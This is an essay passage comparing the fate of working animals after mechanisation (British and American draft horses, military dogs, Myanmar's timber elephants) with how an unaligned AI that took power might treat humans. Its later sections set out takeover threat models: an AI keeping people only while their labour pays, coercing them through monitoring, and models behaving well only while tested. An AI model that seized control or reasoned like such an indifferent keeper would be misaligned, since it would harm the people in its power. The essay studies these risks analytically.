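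An indifferent owner can, however, benefit from somebody else's affection. *Why Should Human-Animal Interactions Be Included in Research of Working Equids' Welfare?* notes that many livestock studies link workers' attitudes and handling to the animals' welfare and productivity. Bayer describes Wilkie's concern that the industry may start to cultivate empathy in its workers for this reason. If a company hired kind stockmen because their cows gave more milk, it would be acting out of self-interest, and its cows would be evidence that self-interest can lead to good treatment. But it would pay for kindness only while the extra milk covered the wages, and it would replace the stockmen once a machine could do the job for less.

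Someone who still wants to count the fond keepers can reply that they became fond of their animals through using them. The Nuer tended their cattle every day because they lived on the milk, and a shepherd spends years with a dog because he needs it on the hill. If use regularly leads to contact, and contact to affection, then being useful did protect these animals, though indirectly. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that use always makes the user callous, but it doesn't apply to an indifferent keeper, who by definition never becomes fond of the animal.

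Even people often work closely with an animal without growing fond of it. London cabmen spent long days behind a horse, but according to Gordon most of them thought of it as a machine. Using animals also keeps a person close to them only while that is the cheapest way to get what he wants. A farmer who milks ten cows by hand has to touch each of them twice a day. If he buys a milking robot to save labour, he can get the same milk without touching any of them.

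## What happened to the animals when the work ended

A tractor replaces the horse, while a milking robot replaces only the farmer's labor, so he still needs the cow. Between about 1900 and 1960, people in Britain and the United States stopped needing nearly all their draft horses, which makes horses the best-documented case of what happens to useful animals when something else does their work for less.

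### How fast the horses went

Britain had more than 3 million horses in 1901, according to the National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War*. The Ashburton Guardian's *Fewer Horses* (1935) reports 1,875,215 in 1924 and 1,246,048 in 1934. The number of van horses fell by 60% in that decade, while thoroughbreds became slightly more common. After that the British record covers only farms, because the government collected no other returns, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1953). *Horses on Farms Today* (Evans, 1951) gives nearly a million working horses on farms in England and Wales in 1910, 549,000 in 1939 and 289,000 in 1950. By 1958 fewer than 100,000 were left on farms in all of Great Britain, according to Ryedale Folk Museum's *The Loss Of the Working Horse In Rural England (Part 1)* (2009).

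The American decline began later and sped up. The census figures in the table come from USDA's *Horses and Mules*.

| Census | Horses and mules on US farms | Average yearly fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | – |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 2.8% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 3.0% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 5.9% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 9.4% |

Engines replaced horses on the streets first. Horses drew 77% of the vehicles entering the City of London in 1911 and less than 1% by 1949. Commercial Motor's *London's 110,000 Horses* reported in 1910 that the city's main omnibus company was getting rid of 60 horses a week. It also claimed that the number of horses in London had fallen from 450,000 to 110,000 in four or five years. London would have had to lose at least 1,300 horses a week for that to be true, so 450,000 was probably far too high.

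Haulage work took longer to end. British railway companies owned 27,826 horses for carting and shunting in 1913 and still had 9,077 in 1945, according to Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*. The last railway horse retired in 1967. On farms in England and Wales, tractors mostly supplemented horses until the late 1930s, then replaced about half the working horses in eleven years.

### The last jobs

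Evans recorded the work of farm horses in the East Midlands between 1948 and 1950 and found that they spent 62% of their hours carting. A man carting fodder to livestock stopped every few yards, so a tractor was hardly any faster than a horse. Horses could also work on ground too wet for tractors. Some highly mechanised farmers in the Lincolnshire fens kept a team mainly to bring in root crops in autumn.

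The American pattern was similar. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that horses and mules mostly pulled light planters and cultivators, especially on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South, where labour was cheap and a tractor cost too much for the acreage. Starkey and Mudamburi (2022), in *Draft animals in the world*, write that engines generally have the greatest advantage over animals in turning things, such as mills and pumps, and less advantage in steady pulling, short trips with many stops, and tight spaces.

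Many of the remaining farm horses did very little work. On three of Evans's farms, six horses averaged 77 hours each in 1949–50, about what a London dray horse worked in a week. The farmers kept them in case the tractor broke down, and could afford to because a horse living mostly on grass cost only about £15 a year. These may have been some of the most comfortable working horses in British history, since their owners had little work for them and no reason to drive them hard.

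These horses' comfort was precarious. Evans, who calculated the cost of each hour's work, thought it hard to justify keeping them at all. Village blacksmiths were also retiring without successors, and a farmer who had to travel miles to have a horse shod might decide he could manage without a spare one.

### Killed, or never bred

People often describe the horse's decline as a mass slaughter, and many horses were slaughtered in post-war Britain. The Spectator's *Horseflesh* (1953) gives 17,000 killed in 1938, 86,000 in 1948 and 62,000 in 1952. Meat was scarce, and butchers and restaurants would pay for horse. In the debate on the *Slaughter Of Animals (Amendment) Bill* (Hansard, 1954), Arthur Moyle MP said that the horse was now "worth more dead than alive". He had expected to find worn-out animals at the slaughterhouses he visited, but saw 60 to 70 young, healthy cart-horses.

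But a herd can shrink without anybody killing an animal early. Suppose every horse lives 18 years, the figure Evans uses as an illustration, and a herd has equal numbers of every age. If the owners stop breeding horses, one eighteenth of the original herd dies each year, and the herd halves in nine years.

Breeding collapsed in England and Wales, from 91 horses under a year old for every 1,000 in work in 1939 to 35 in 1950. The total number of horses on farms fell from 846,000 to 417,000. If the number of foals fell steadily, some 310,000 joined the herd in those eleven years. If horses lived 18 years, about 517,000 would have died of old age. Those births and deaths alone would have shrunk the herd by roughly 205,000, a little under half the actual fall. The remaining 220,000 or so must have left the farms early, mostly for slaughter.

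The answer depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. If horses lived 14 years, too few births would explain about four-fifths of the fall. The 1939 herd was also probably older than the calculation assumes, because breeding had been declining for decades, and more animals die naturally in an older herd. A reasonable guess is that reduced breeding accounted for between half and four-fifths of the decline in these years.

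The Blue Cross, a charity, said in 1952 that Britain had slaughtered 719,500 farm horses since 1939, which is broadly consistent with the yearly numbers. Its larger estimate, that the country had lost 1.5 million horses in 14 years, can't be right if the 1934 count was even roughly correct, because Britain no longer had that many.

The American census counted young horses separately, which allows a better estimate. USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* shows 1.73 million surviving colts born in 1909 and 495,000 born in 1929. In the table below, the numbers of young horses added are estimates that fill in the years between censuses, and the numbers of horses that left are calculated to make the totals balance. The table excludes mules.

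| Millions of horses | 1910–20 | 1920–30 | 1930–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On farms at the start | 19.8 | 19.8 | 13.5 |
| Young horses added | 14.2 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Horses that died or left | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| On farms at the end | 19.8 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Yearly loss as a share of the herd | 7.4% | 7.5% | 6.9% |

Horses left American farms at about the same rate in all three decades. Farmers in the 1920s had apparently stopped replacing their horses, rather than getting rid of them faster. On these figures, fewer births can explain nearly all of the decline up to 1940. But many of the horses that left farms in the 1910s went to cities or to the armies of the First World War. As those buyers disappeared, more of the horses leaving must have died on the farm or gone for meat, so killing could have increased somewhat even though the total leaving stayed steady.

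Between 1950 and 1958, by contrast, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by about 4.4 million. A yearly loss of 7% would account for only about 3.4 million of that, even if nobody bred any foals. By Csorba's figures, inspected plants turned more than 1.8 million horses and mules into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, between 1951 and 1958. Some were old, since a herd with few foals ages quickly, but others probably had years left.

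The speed at which engines replaced horses made a large difference to the animals. When engines spread slowly, owners could keep working the horses they had and not buy more. London's stable owners did this in 1910, when Commercial Motor described them as having "starved" their renewals. When engines spread faster than horses died, or when meat became expensive, killing healthy horses became profitable. Leaving horses unbred cut no lives short, but a five-year-old cart-horse killed in 1953 might otherwise have lived until the mid-1960s. An early death may have been kinder for an old cab horse facing years of rougher work.

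### Railway horses and their friends

Horses in towns had a better chance of rescue than horses on farms, because more people knew them. They stopped at the same doors every day, and customers fed them and learned their names. When British Railways began replacing its horses with electric vehicles, people in many towns campaigned to save them, and local newspapers printed many stories about the campaigns. In Northampton in 1954, a shopkeeper and two animal charities raised £540 in under three weeks to buy the nine horses at the town's Castle Station. Two of them, Ben and Joe, galloped off together when they reached their new field.

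That was £60 a horse. At that price, the 9,077 railway horses of 1945 would have cost about £545,000, not including their keep. The railway agreed to sell one charity as many redundant horses as the charity could afford, so the number saved depended on public donations.

Parliament did less. In April 1951, the minister of agriculture told the Commons that controls on killing horses were neither necessary nor desirable (Hansard). Moyle had wanted to make owners legally responsible for their horses after the animals stopped working, but his advisers talked him out of it. His bill instead dealt with the conditions in which horses awaited slaughter and were killed.

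### Turnspit dogs and dogs of war

Mechanical spits could do the turnspit dog's work. Some ran on a falling weight or clockwork, and others on a fan in the chimney turned by rising hot air. Kitchen ranges later made open-fire roasting less common. Turnspit dogs were rare by the middle of the nineteenth century, and the type had disappeared by 1900. Nobody counted them, but mechanical spits spread over more than a century, many times a dog's lifespan, so the type could have died out without owners killing any working dogs. People described turnspits as ugly and bad-tempered, and few seem to have wanted one as a pet, though Queen Victoria is said to have kept some retired ones.

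About 4,000 dogs served with American forces in the Vietnam War as sentries, scouts and trackers, and only around 200 came home. Some died during the war, and the military put down many of the others or gave them to the South Vietnamese army. Officials worried that returning dogs would bring back a tropical disease, but the military also classed them as equipment. Many handlers had trusted a dog with their lives and were as attached to it as any keeper in the earlier sections. They would gladly have taken the dog home, but they didn't own it.

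American families donated many of the dogs that served with the US military in the Second World War. After the war, the military retrained large numbers of them for civilian life and sent them home. The donors still wanted them, and the military had reason not to disappoint the public.

Congress passed a law in 2000 that let former handlers and other suitable people adopt retired military dogs, after a handler failed to get permission to adopt his ageing partner, Robby. The law came too late for Robby, whom the military put down early in 2001. Congress later gave former handlers priority. Adoption costs the armed forces little, so expense probably doesn't explain why the change took a quarter of a century after Vietnam.

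### Elephants without logs

Myanmar banned the export of raw logs in April 2014. In 2016 it halted logging for a year nationwide and for ten years in the Bago hills. The vet Khyne U Mar, who had studied timber elephants, told *The New York Times* that year that about 2,500 of the country's roughly 5,500 captive elephants were out of work.

The elephants survived the end of their work better than the cart-horses did. The state enterprise kept its elephants, with their mahouts and vets, and opened some camps to tourists. An idle elephant could still feed itself in the forest, and its owner could not legally sell it for meat. Private owners had more trouble, because they still had mahouts to pay. Some complained that their idle elephants were getting fat and hard to handle. Traders smuggled other elephants into Thailand for tourism.

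Foreign tourism then collapsed, first with the pandemic in 2020 and then with the military coup of February 2021. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on the timber enterprise the same year, and fighting spread through much of the country. Reliable figures on the elephants' care since then are scarce. The herd can't shrink quickly. Even if the enterprise stopped breeding elephants, halving the herd would take about two decades, assuming they live 40 years. An elephant that was 20 when the export ban began will not reach retirement age until 2049.

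After Thailand banned logging in 1989, many of its timber elephants went into tourism, and some mahouts walked theirs through city streets, selling food for passers-by to give them. World Animal Protection surveyed tourist venues across Asia in 2017 and judged that about three-quarters of nearly 3,000 elephants lived in severely inadequate conditions, often on short chains when they weren't giving rides. It is a campaign group and set its own standards, but a chained elephant clearly lacks much of what a timber elephant had when it was released into the forest at night. A tourist camp near a town has no forest where its elephants can roam, and it has to buy their food.

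### Kept for pleasure

Britain still has about 850,000 horses, down from 2.7 million in 1917, according to a magazine column, *Predictions the motorcar will cease to exist in 100 years* (Philip, 2024). The American Horse Council, an industry body, estimated 6.6 million in the United States in 2023. Most now belong to people who ride, race or show them, or who like having a horse.

Leisure horses rarely die of overwork. Many have a vet and a field, paid for by an owner who earns money elsewhere. The average leisure horse is almost certainly better off than a London cab horse was, but it is less clearly better off than a brewery horse, or a farm horse working 77 hours a year on grass. It may spend most of the day alone in a stable, and an affectionate owner may overfeed it. Robin and colleagues found in 2015 that about 31% of pleasure horses in Great Britain were obese, based on their owners'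 scores. Obesity raises the risk of laminitis, a very painful disease of the feet.

Being liked doesn't always protect a horse for life. Riders outgrow ponies, trainers give up on slow racehorses, and a horse sold several times may end up with a dealer who buys for slaughter. In the early 2010s, more than 100,000 horses a year left the United States for slaughterhouses in Canada and Mexico. Racehorses also still face some of the old pressures, since an owner can win money by racing a horse at the risk of injuring its legs.

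The bulldog shows that people's affection for an animal can lead them to harm it. Its ancestors attacked tethered bulls for sport until the ban on baiting in 1835. People who liked the dogs kept them as companions and bred them for ever flatter faces, which made breathing difficult. In 2022, researchers at Britain's Royal Veterinary College reported that the odds of having at least one disorder in a year were about twice as high for English bulldogs as for other dogs. Few people would want baiting back, but a breeder who selects for a face that buyers like can neglect the dog's comfort, much as an egg producer neglects the hen's when selecting for eggs.

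### How long usefulness protects

Years of training protect an animal with an indifferent keeper only as long as replacing it means training another. That protection ends once a machine, such as a tractor, can do the work. Evans found that farms in England and Wales had about three fewer working horses for each tractor they added between 1939 and 1950.

Excellent animals lost this protection along with mediocre ones. A steady plough horse was hard to replace in 1935, but by 1950 its owner might value it mainly for emergencies, even though the horse itself had not changed. Some owners kept their horses for a while longer because grass was cheap, while others sent theirs to slaughter early because meat prices were high.

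Once the work ended, an animal needed someone who cared about it and was able to help. The Northampton shopkeeper had never worked with the station's horses, but he could raise £540. The handlers in Vietnam had lived and worked with their dogs but had to leave most of them behind.

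## Whether an AI would have the same reasons to treat humans well

Suppose an AI gained power over people while it still needed their work, but did not have their welfare as a goal. Researchers would call such an AI unaligned. It would be an indifferent keeper, so people could count on good treatment only where it served the AI's goals. The AI would face the same choice as a brewery deciding whether to spare a horse or wear it out. Whether an AI could gain that much power is a separate question.

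### How long an AI would need people

AI systems already hire people. On RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) pay people to do physical tasks. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 job ads, including ones for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton at $100 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention paid somebody to bring more beer when supplies were running low. The company's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions a laundromat managed by an AI. The company also predicts that AI will increase the demand for human work, though it has a business interest in saying so.

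An AI needs electricity and chips to keep running. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI research organisation METR, calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could keep copying itself after every human died. Its robots would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, make chips from it and construct buildings to hold them. An AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon shut down. But Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks, in which case people's position would be closest to that of working animals.

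In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about how long AI will depend on people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and thinks it more likely than not that AI will need none within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

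Lee's doubts are mostly about robots' bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and heal when cut, and human bodies can work for decades, whereas a robot isn't worth having if its elbow motor wears out every week. The remaining jobs are also scattered, and someone has to be at a mine in Chile to work there or get into a crawl space to reach a cable. Much of what chip workers know about their machines is also unwritten. Cotra thinks robots lack good brains more than good bodies. She expects companies to train AI on chip workers' skills because it would be profitable, and AI to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

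Part of the disagreement is about how fast robots would multiply once they were good enough. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tentatively estimate that, with plenty of AI to plan and design, the number of robots could double in about a year using current physical technology. If the world started with 10,000 humanoid robots that could do human work and needed 100 million, the lower of two figures Lee mentions, one doubling a year would get there in a little over thirteen years. Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper to make. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, near the middle of their range, it would take less than six years. Neither period has started, because today's humanoid robots are not yet very useful.

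Before then, AI could make human workers more productive. Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI tells them what to do next. They guess that this would roughly double the average worker's output, that better management would triple the average firm's output, and that people leaving desk jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together these guesses imply about ten times today's physical output. They call their paper a rough research note, but if they are even partly right, an AI would at first want more manual workers.

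Automation can also leave people with plenty of work for a while. Lee expects robots to do 95–99% of many jobs, with a person handling the rest. If robots did 99% of a job and the world wanted a hundred times as much of the product, the job would take as many people as before. Railways likewise left plenty of work for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations until lorries took over that work too.

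### The price of another worker

A person takes about twenty years to raise, slightly longer than a timber elephant does. But an AI that took over tomorrow wouldn't have to raise anyone, because billions of adults are already alive. It would be in a similar position to Myanmar's timber enterprise before the 1990s, when managers could replace a lost elephant by having another caught in the forest.

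If AI systems need 50 million people, a figure within the range Cotra guesses, they need about one in 160 of those alive. Many people also seem willing to do the work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by RentAHuman's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July 2026. Even if the number of job ads had grown tenfold since February, there would have been about seven people for each ad. Signing up is easy, so the count probably exaggerates how many are ready to work. But the shortage of jobs seems real. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes trying to find work on the site for two days and earning nothing.

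Job training should protect some workers more than others, since an experienced chip technician is harder to replace than someone who counts pigeons. But an AI that can guide a newcomer through an earpiece relies less on the technician's experience, and Davidson and Hadshar note that being directed by AI could make workers more interchangeable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that earpieces cut the cost of replacing a technician from $250,000 to $10,000. An indifferent AI would then pay no more than $10,000 for an operation to save her life, even if her work were worth as much as before.

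Children would be worse off. If Cotra is right that AI will probably manage without people within ten years, a child born today would grow up too late to be useful, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to feed it. If Lee's median is right, the same child could work for about thirty years. Even then, at 5% interest, a dollar's worth of work done twenty years from now is worth only 38 cents today. An AI might still let parents raise their children, but only to keep the parents happy and working. If an AI were confident that robots were coming, children could therefore suffer years before the robots arrived. Horse owners similarly stopped breeding replacements while their existing horses were still working.

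### Would misery spoil the work?

Some human work suffers when people are unhappy. Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward followed sales staff at British Telecom's call centres for six months and found that they sold more in weeks when they were happier. The researchers used mood changes caused by local weather to check that mood affected sales, and not only the reverse. But the range of moods in a call centre is narrow compared with what a captive worker might go through, and AI could take over phone sales early. An AI might not need people for work that depends on charm or imagination, so such work may protect them least.

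Some of the physical jobs that remained, such as carrying boxes, would mostly take effort, and Fenoaltea's account of slavery predicts that an owner would use pain to get it. Others, such as maintaining a chip factory, would take care. A single machine for printing patterns on chips can cost more than $100 million, so a frightened technician who damaged one could lose the AI more money than it would cost to treat her well for life. She would be in a better position than the Roman vineyard slave because far more property would depend on her care.

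Sensors and earpieces could weaken this protection by breaking a job that needs care into simple steps, so that a nervous worker made fewer costly mistakes. They would also make it easier to see whether someone had worked properly, which on Dari-Mattiacci's account makes threats cheaper than rewards. But if fear itself makes people careless, as Fenoaltea thought, even accurate punishment would spoil work that needs care. Davidson and Hadshar, who discuss monitoring as a way to raise output, concede that raising it this way might reduce freedom.

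An AI might also select for people who mind their treatment less. Dog breeders select for dogs so keen to work that they ignore thirst. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, imagining an AI that values symmetry and, improbably, finds humans very symmetrical. They argue that it would still have no reason to keep the people now alive, because it could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer more symmetrical ones and store them with few resources. They make the same argument about xAI's plan to build an AI that cares about truth, which assumes that such an AI would value humans as a source of truth. Breeding takes a generation, so it matters only if an AI needs people for decades, or wants them for their own sake in some odd way.

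Even a valued worker might have a poor life outside work. Sleep, food and health affect performance in almost any physical job, so a keeper that wanted the work would have reason to provide them. Seeing friends or choosing where to live might have little effect on a technician's output, just as bedding had little effect on how long New Zealand farm dogs stayed in work. No study has measured how much of a good human life an employer could remove before output fell, but it may be quite a lot, since prisoners and slaves have done a great deal of useful work.

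### What talking would change

Katja Grace (2023) thinks humans don't trade with ants because they have no way to propose a deal, even though ants could do useful work. Ants could clean inside pipes, chase pests off crops or look for leaks inside a wall, and nobody can force them to. By her rough estimate, a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, so $5 a day would pay them well and still cost less than a human cleaner. The lack of trade with ants is often given as a reason to doubt that an AI would trade with humans, but an AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face that obstacle.

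Because people can talk, an AI would also avoid some of the mistakes that hurt animals. Donkeys often hide signs of pain, and McGuckian took ten years to rehouse his coughing pigs. A person can say that her back hurts, or that the night shift is causing accidents. An AI that stood to gain from treating people better would learn of these problems quickly, and it would also learn which complaints it could ignore without losing output.

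Readers who replied to Grace pointed out that communication doesn't guarantee trade. People communicate with dogs well enough to get skilled work from them, such as acting in films, but the trainer gets the salary and the dog gets a biscuit. Slave owners could talk to their slaves, but the slaves had no right to refuse, and their owners could sell or whip them. Grace shows that both sides could gain from a deal, but how much the weaker side gets depends on what happens to it if it refuses.

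Another objection is that an AI might have nothing left to buy from people. Grace agrees that people may at some point be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people, but she doubts this will happen as soon as AI becomes powerful and expects people to keep some niche uses for a while. One reader pointed to comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose a robot can do ten repairs or make ten parts in an hour, while a person can do five repairs or make one part. The robot gives up one part for each repair it does, while the person gives up only a fifth of a part, so the robot should make parts and leave the repairs to the person.

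The principle of comparative advantage assumes that the person is there and has to be fed anyway. If the land and energy that support one person could run another robot, an AI that controlled those resources could replace the person and get ten repairs an hour instead of five. A plough horse still had a comparative advantage on wet ground in 1950, but it couldn't stop the farmer from using its pasture for something else. Comparative advantage would therefore protect people much better if they owned the land they lived on and could defend their claim to it.

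The ability to speak and plan also makes people more dangerous than horses. Suppose each worker earns an AI $50,000 a year, but one in 100 would do $10 million of damage if given the chance. The expected damage is $100,000 per worker, so the AI would do better with no workers. If good treatment reduced saboteurs to one in 1,000, the expected damage would fall to $10,000, and the AI would pay up to $40,000 a year per worker for that treatment. But if cameras and locked doors had the same effect for $5,000, it would buy those instead. Mahouts likewise break in elephant calves by force, partly because an untamed elephant can kill its handler.

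Workers can also organise, which no herd has ever done. Cotra says it matters for predicting a takeover whether AI systems need a million people or a thousand, since they could more easily find a thousand who were willing or could be coerced. The number needed would also affect people's bargaining power. If tens of millions of workers stopped together, they could shut down the power supply of an AI that had no robots to replace them. That would give people more power over their keeper than any animal had, but only while the AI still needed many of them and couldn't stop them from acting together.

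### Whether an AI would care

When horses were no longer needed for work, some survived because people liked them. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say this is the only reason most of the remaining horses are alive. They add that even fewer would remain if somebody invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. They argue that people could survive a superintelligent AI only by staying useful to it or by being something it cared about. They expect people to stop being useful, and think an AI built in a race between companies is unlikely to care about people even slightly.

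Others are more hopeful because of how developers build current systems. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and developers then train it further to be helpful. Human writing is full of concern for other people, and some of that concern might survive in a much more capable system. Even slight concern might be enough, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and an AI that could collect the rest would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. The invented keeper also gave up little by acting on a slight fondness.

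Leaving Earth to people could be a bigger sacrifice for an AI than the planet's share of sunlight suggests. The AI's first mines and factories would have to be on Earth, so sparing people might slow it down when speed mattered most. People left alone might also build a rival AI. Moreover, a model can predict what a caring person would write without caring about anyone. If an AI did care, it might care about something close to human welfare but not the same, such as cheerful conversation, and shape people to supply it. Bulldog breeders love their dogs but have similarly bred them for faces that make it hard to breathe.

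Researchers have begun to test how language models regard animals, the beings over which people already have most power. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 everyday remarks that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned fur more often than meat, much as people in the West do. Newer or more capable models did not consistently condemn more of the remarks.

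In another part of the study, seven models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save. They nearly always chose one human over several dogs or pigs, even 100, and preferred the human more strongly than people did in earlier experiments. But they showed no preference between a human and a chimpanzee of equal mental ability, and when the chimpanzee was more able, five of the seven favoured it. People given the same questions favoured the human every time.

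The chimpanzee result is worrying for anyone who hopes an AI will value people, because a system that ranked beings by mental ability might rank itself far above humans. It is also weak evidence, because the questions described each individual's mental ability, which may have led the models to give it more weight than they usually would. Jotautaitė and colleagues say it is unclear whether drawing attention to an irrelevant trait would have had the same effect.

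What a model says about animals may differ from what it does. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents that could search for outings and buy tickets. For example, a customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville without mentioning animals. The options included a bullfight, a tour of a bull-breeding farm and five outings that harmed no animal, such as a flamenco show. Across thirteen such requests, an agent that picked at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine did so between 19% and about 40% of the time.

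A travel agent who cared about animals should easily do better than random choice. But Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made a harmful outing the closest match to each request, so an agent that thought only about pleasing the customer could have scored close to zero. They have not yet tested human travel agents, who might do no better.

The results also differed between animals. The models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time, and they nearly always booked New York's horse-drawn carriages. In general, they avoided an activity more often when welfare made up a larger share of what people wrote and searched for about it. With only thirteen activities, that link is uncertain, but it suggests that the models had learned particular human complaints rather than a general concern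 for animals. If so, training on human text may benefit people, because human writing contains far more objections to harming people than to riding camels.

The same bookings also support a more pessimistic reading. A future AI might be kind to people if models learn from us how to treat people, but it might treat us as we treat pigs if they learn how a stronger species treats a weaker one. Neither study shows which of these models learn, because humans are the stronger species in both.

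When Brazilek and colleagues told the models that they worked for a travel company that favoured outings good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, the share of harmless bookings rose by an average of 48 percentage points, though three of the ten models still did no better than chance. This is encouraging for a company that wants a kinder booking system today, but less reassuring about an AI that has taken control, because nobody could give it such an instruction or make it comply.

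The tests have other limits as evidence about a far more capable system. None of the models had any power over the animals beyond buying a ticket, and none stood to gain by harming them. A later system may also be trained differently, or behave well because it knows it is being tested. A search of 3,120 transcripts from the travel test found no sign of this in the tested models, but a single small model did the search and looked only for explicit remarks. Repeating the tests with successive models would show whether concern for animals is growing, though a model that behaved perfectly in all of them might still behave differently once it no longer had to answer to anyone.

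### Lasting mutual benefit

Some people think an AI might treat humans well indefinitely without caring about them. They point to bees, which people could exterminate but protect because crops need pollinating. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves hunt rodents among their young, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. Powerful creatures also ignore or avoid most others they encounter, since fighting takes effort and risks injury. On this view, greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as conquest, so it gives no reason to expect conquest.

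But a more capable AI could also more easily build substitutes for what humans provide, which could weaken its reasons to treat them well. Growers need bees because they have no cheaper way to pollinate an orchard. If a cheaper machine could do it, they would have no more reason to pay for hives than farmers had to keep plough horses once they had tractors. Even while bees are useful, they aren't always treated well. Some beekeepers truck hives long distances between crops, and many take the honey and feed the bees syrup instead. Animals that people ignore are no safer, since people who clear a forest for farmland destroy the habitat of animals they rarely have anything against.

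Like bees and grazing cattle, people largely feed and house themselves. An AI that wanted their labour might find it cheapest to leave them in their own towns, growing their own food and raising their own children, and to deal with them only at work. This could benefit people as cheap grass benefits dairy cows, but only as long as there was no more profitable use for the land. An AI that wanted the fields for solar panels or data centres would have the same reason to move people into dense housing that a farmer has to bring his cows indoors when rents rise.

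Many AI systems competing for workers who could quit might treat people better than a single system would. Someone who uses RentAHuman today can turn down a job, and an agent that offers too little won't find anyone to do it. Davidson and Hadshar think wages for physical work might rise at first, but they aren't sure, because many people would be looking for such work. If workers could not leave, competition could make their treatment worse, as it did for Fraser's pigs, because the AI systems that spent the most on workers' comfort would fall behind the others.

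### Well kept, but not free

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects even to the best of these outcomes. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if people were lucky, the machines might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow thinks this would be a disaster however kind the machines were. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests. On this view, a gentle master still dominates his slave, because he could change his mind.

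On this view, a government can limit what people do without dominating them if they can contest its decisions and, in the end, remove it. Nobody could remove an AI powerful enough to defeat any attempt to control it. It might consult people about everything and always follow their wishes, but they would still be free only for as long as it chose. Sparrow considers the reply that developers might build an AI that could never want to harm people. He doubts that anyone could build a superintelligent machine this way, and thinks people would still be at its mercy if it could harm them if it wanted to. He concludes that the prospect of an AI this powerful is a reason to halt the research that might create it.

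Sparrow's argument doesn't show that a well-kept person's life wouldn't be worth living. The brewery horse was entirely in its owner's power, but its life there was probably worth living. Small children can also be happy even though their parents have great power over them, but the law restrains parents and the children eventually grow up.

But power over people can affect how they feel if they know about it. A dray horse couldn't know that the brewery would sell it at the first sign of weakness, or that engineers were building lorries. A person kept by an AI could follow its progress with robots and work out roughly when it would stop needing her. Sparrow thinks people in this position would have reason to flatter the AI and would find it hard to plan their lives. If so, the same food, housing and hours of work might give a person a worse life than they gave a horse, even if the AI never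 interfered with her.
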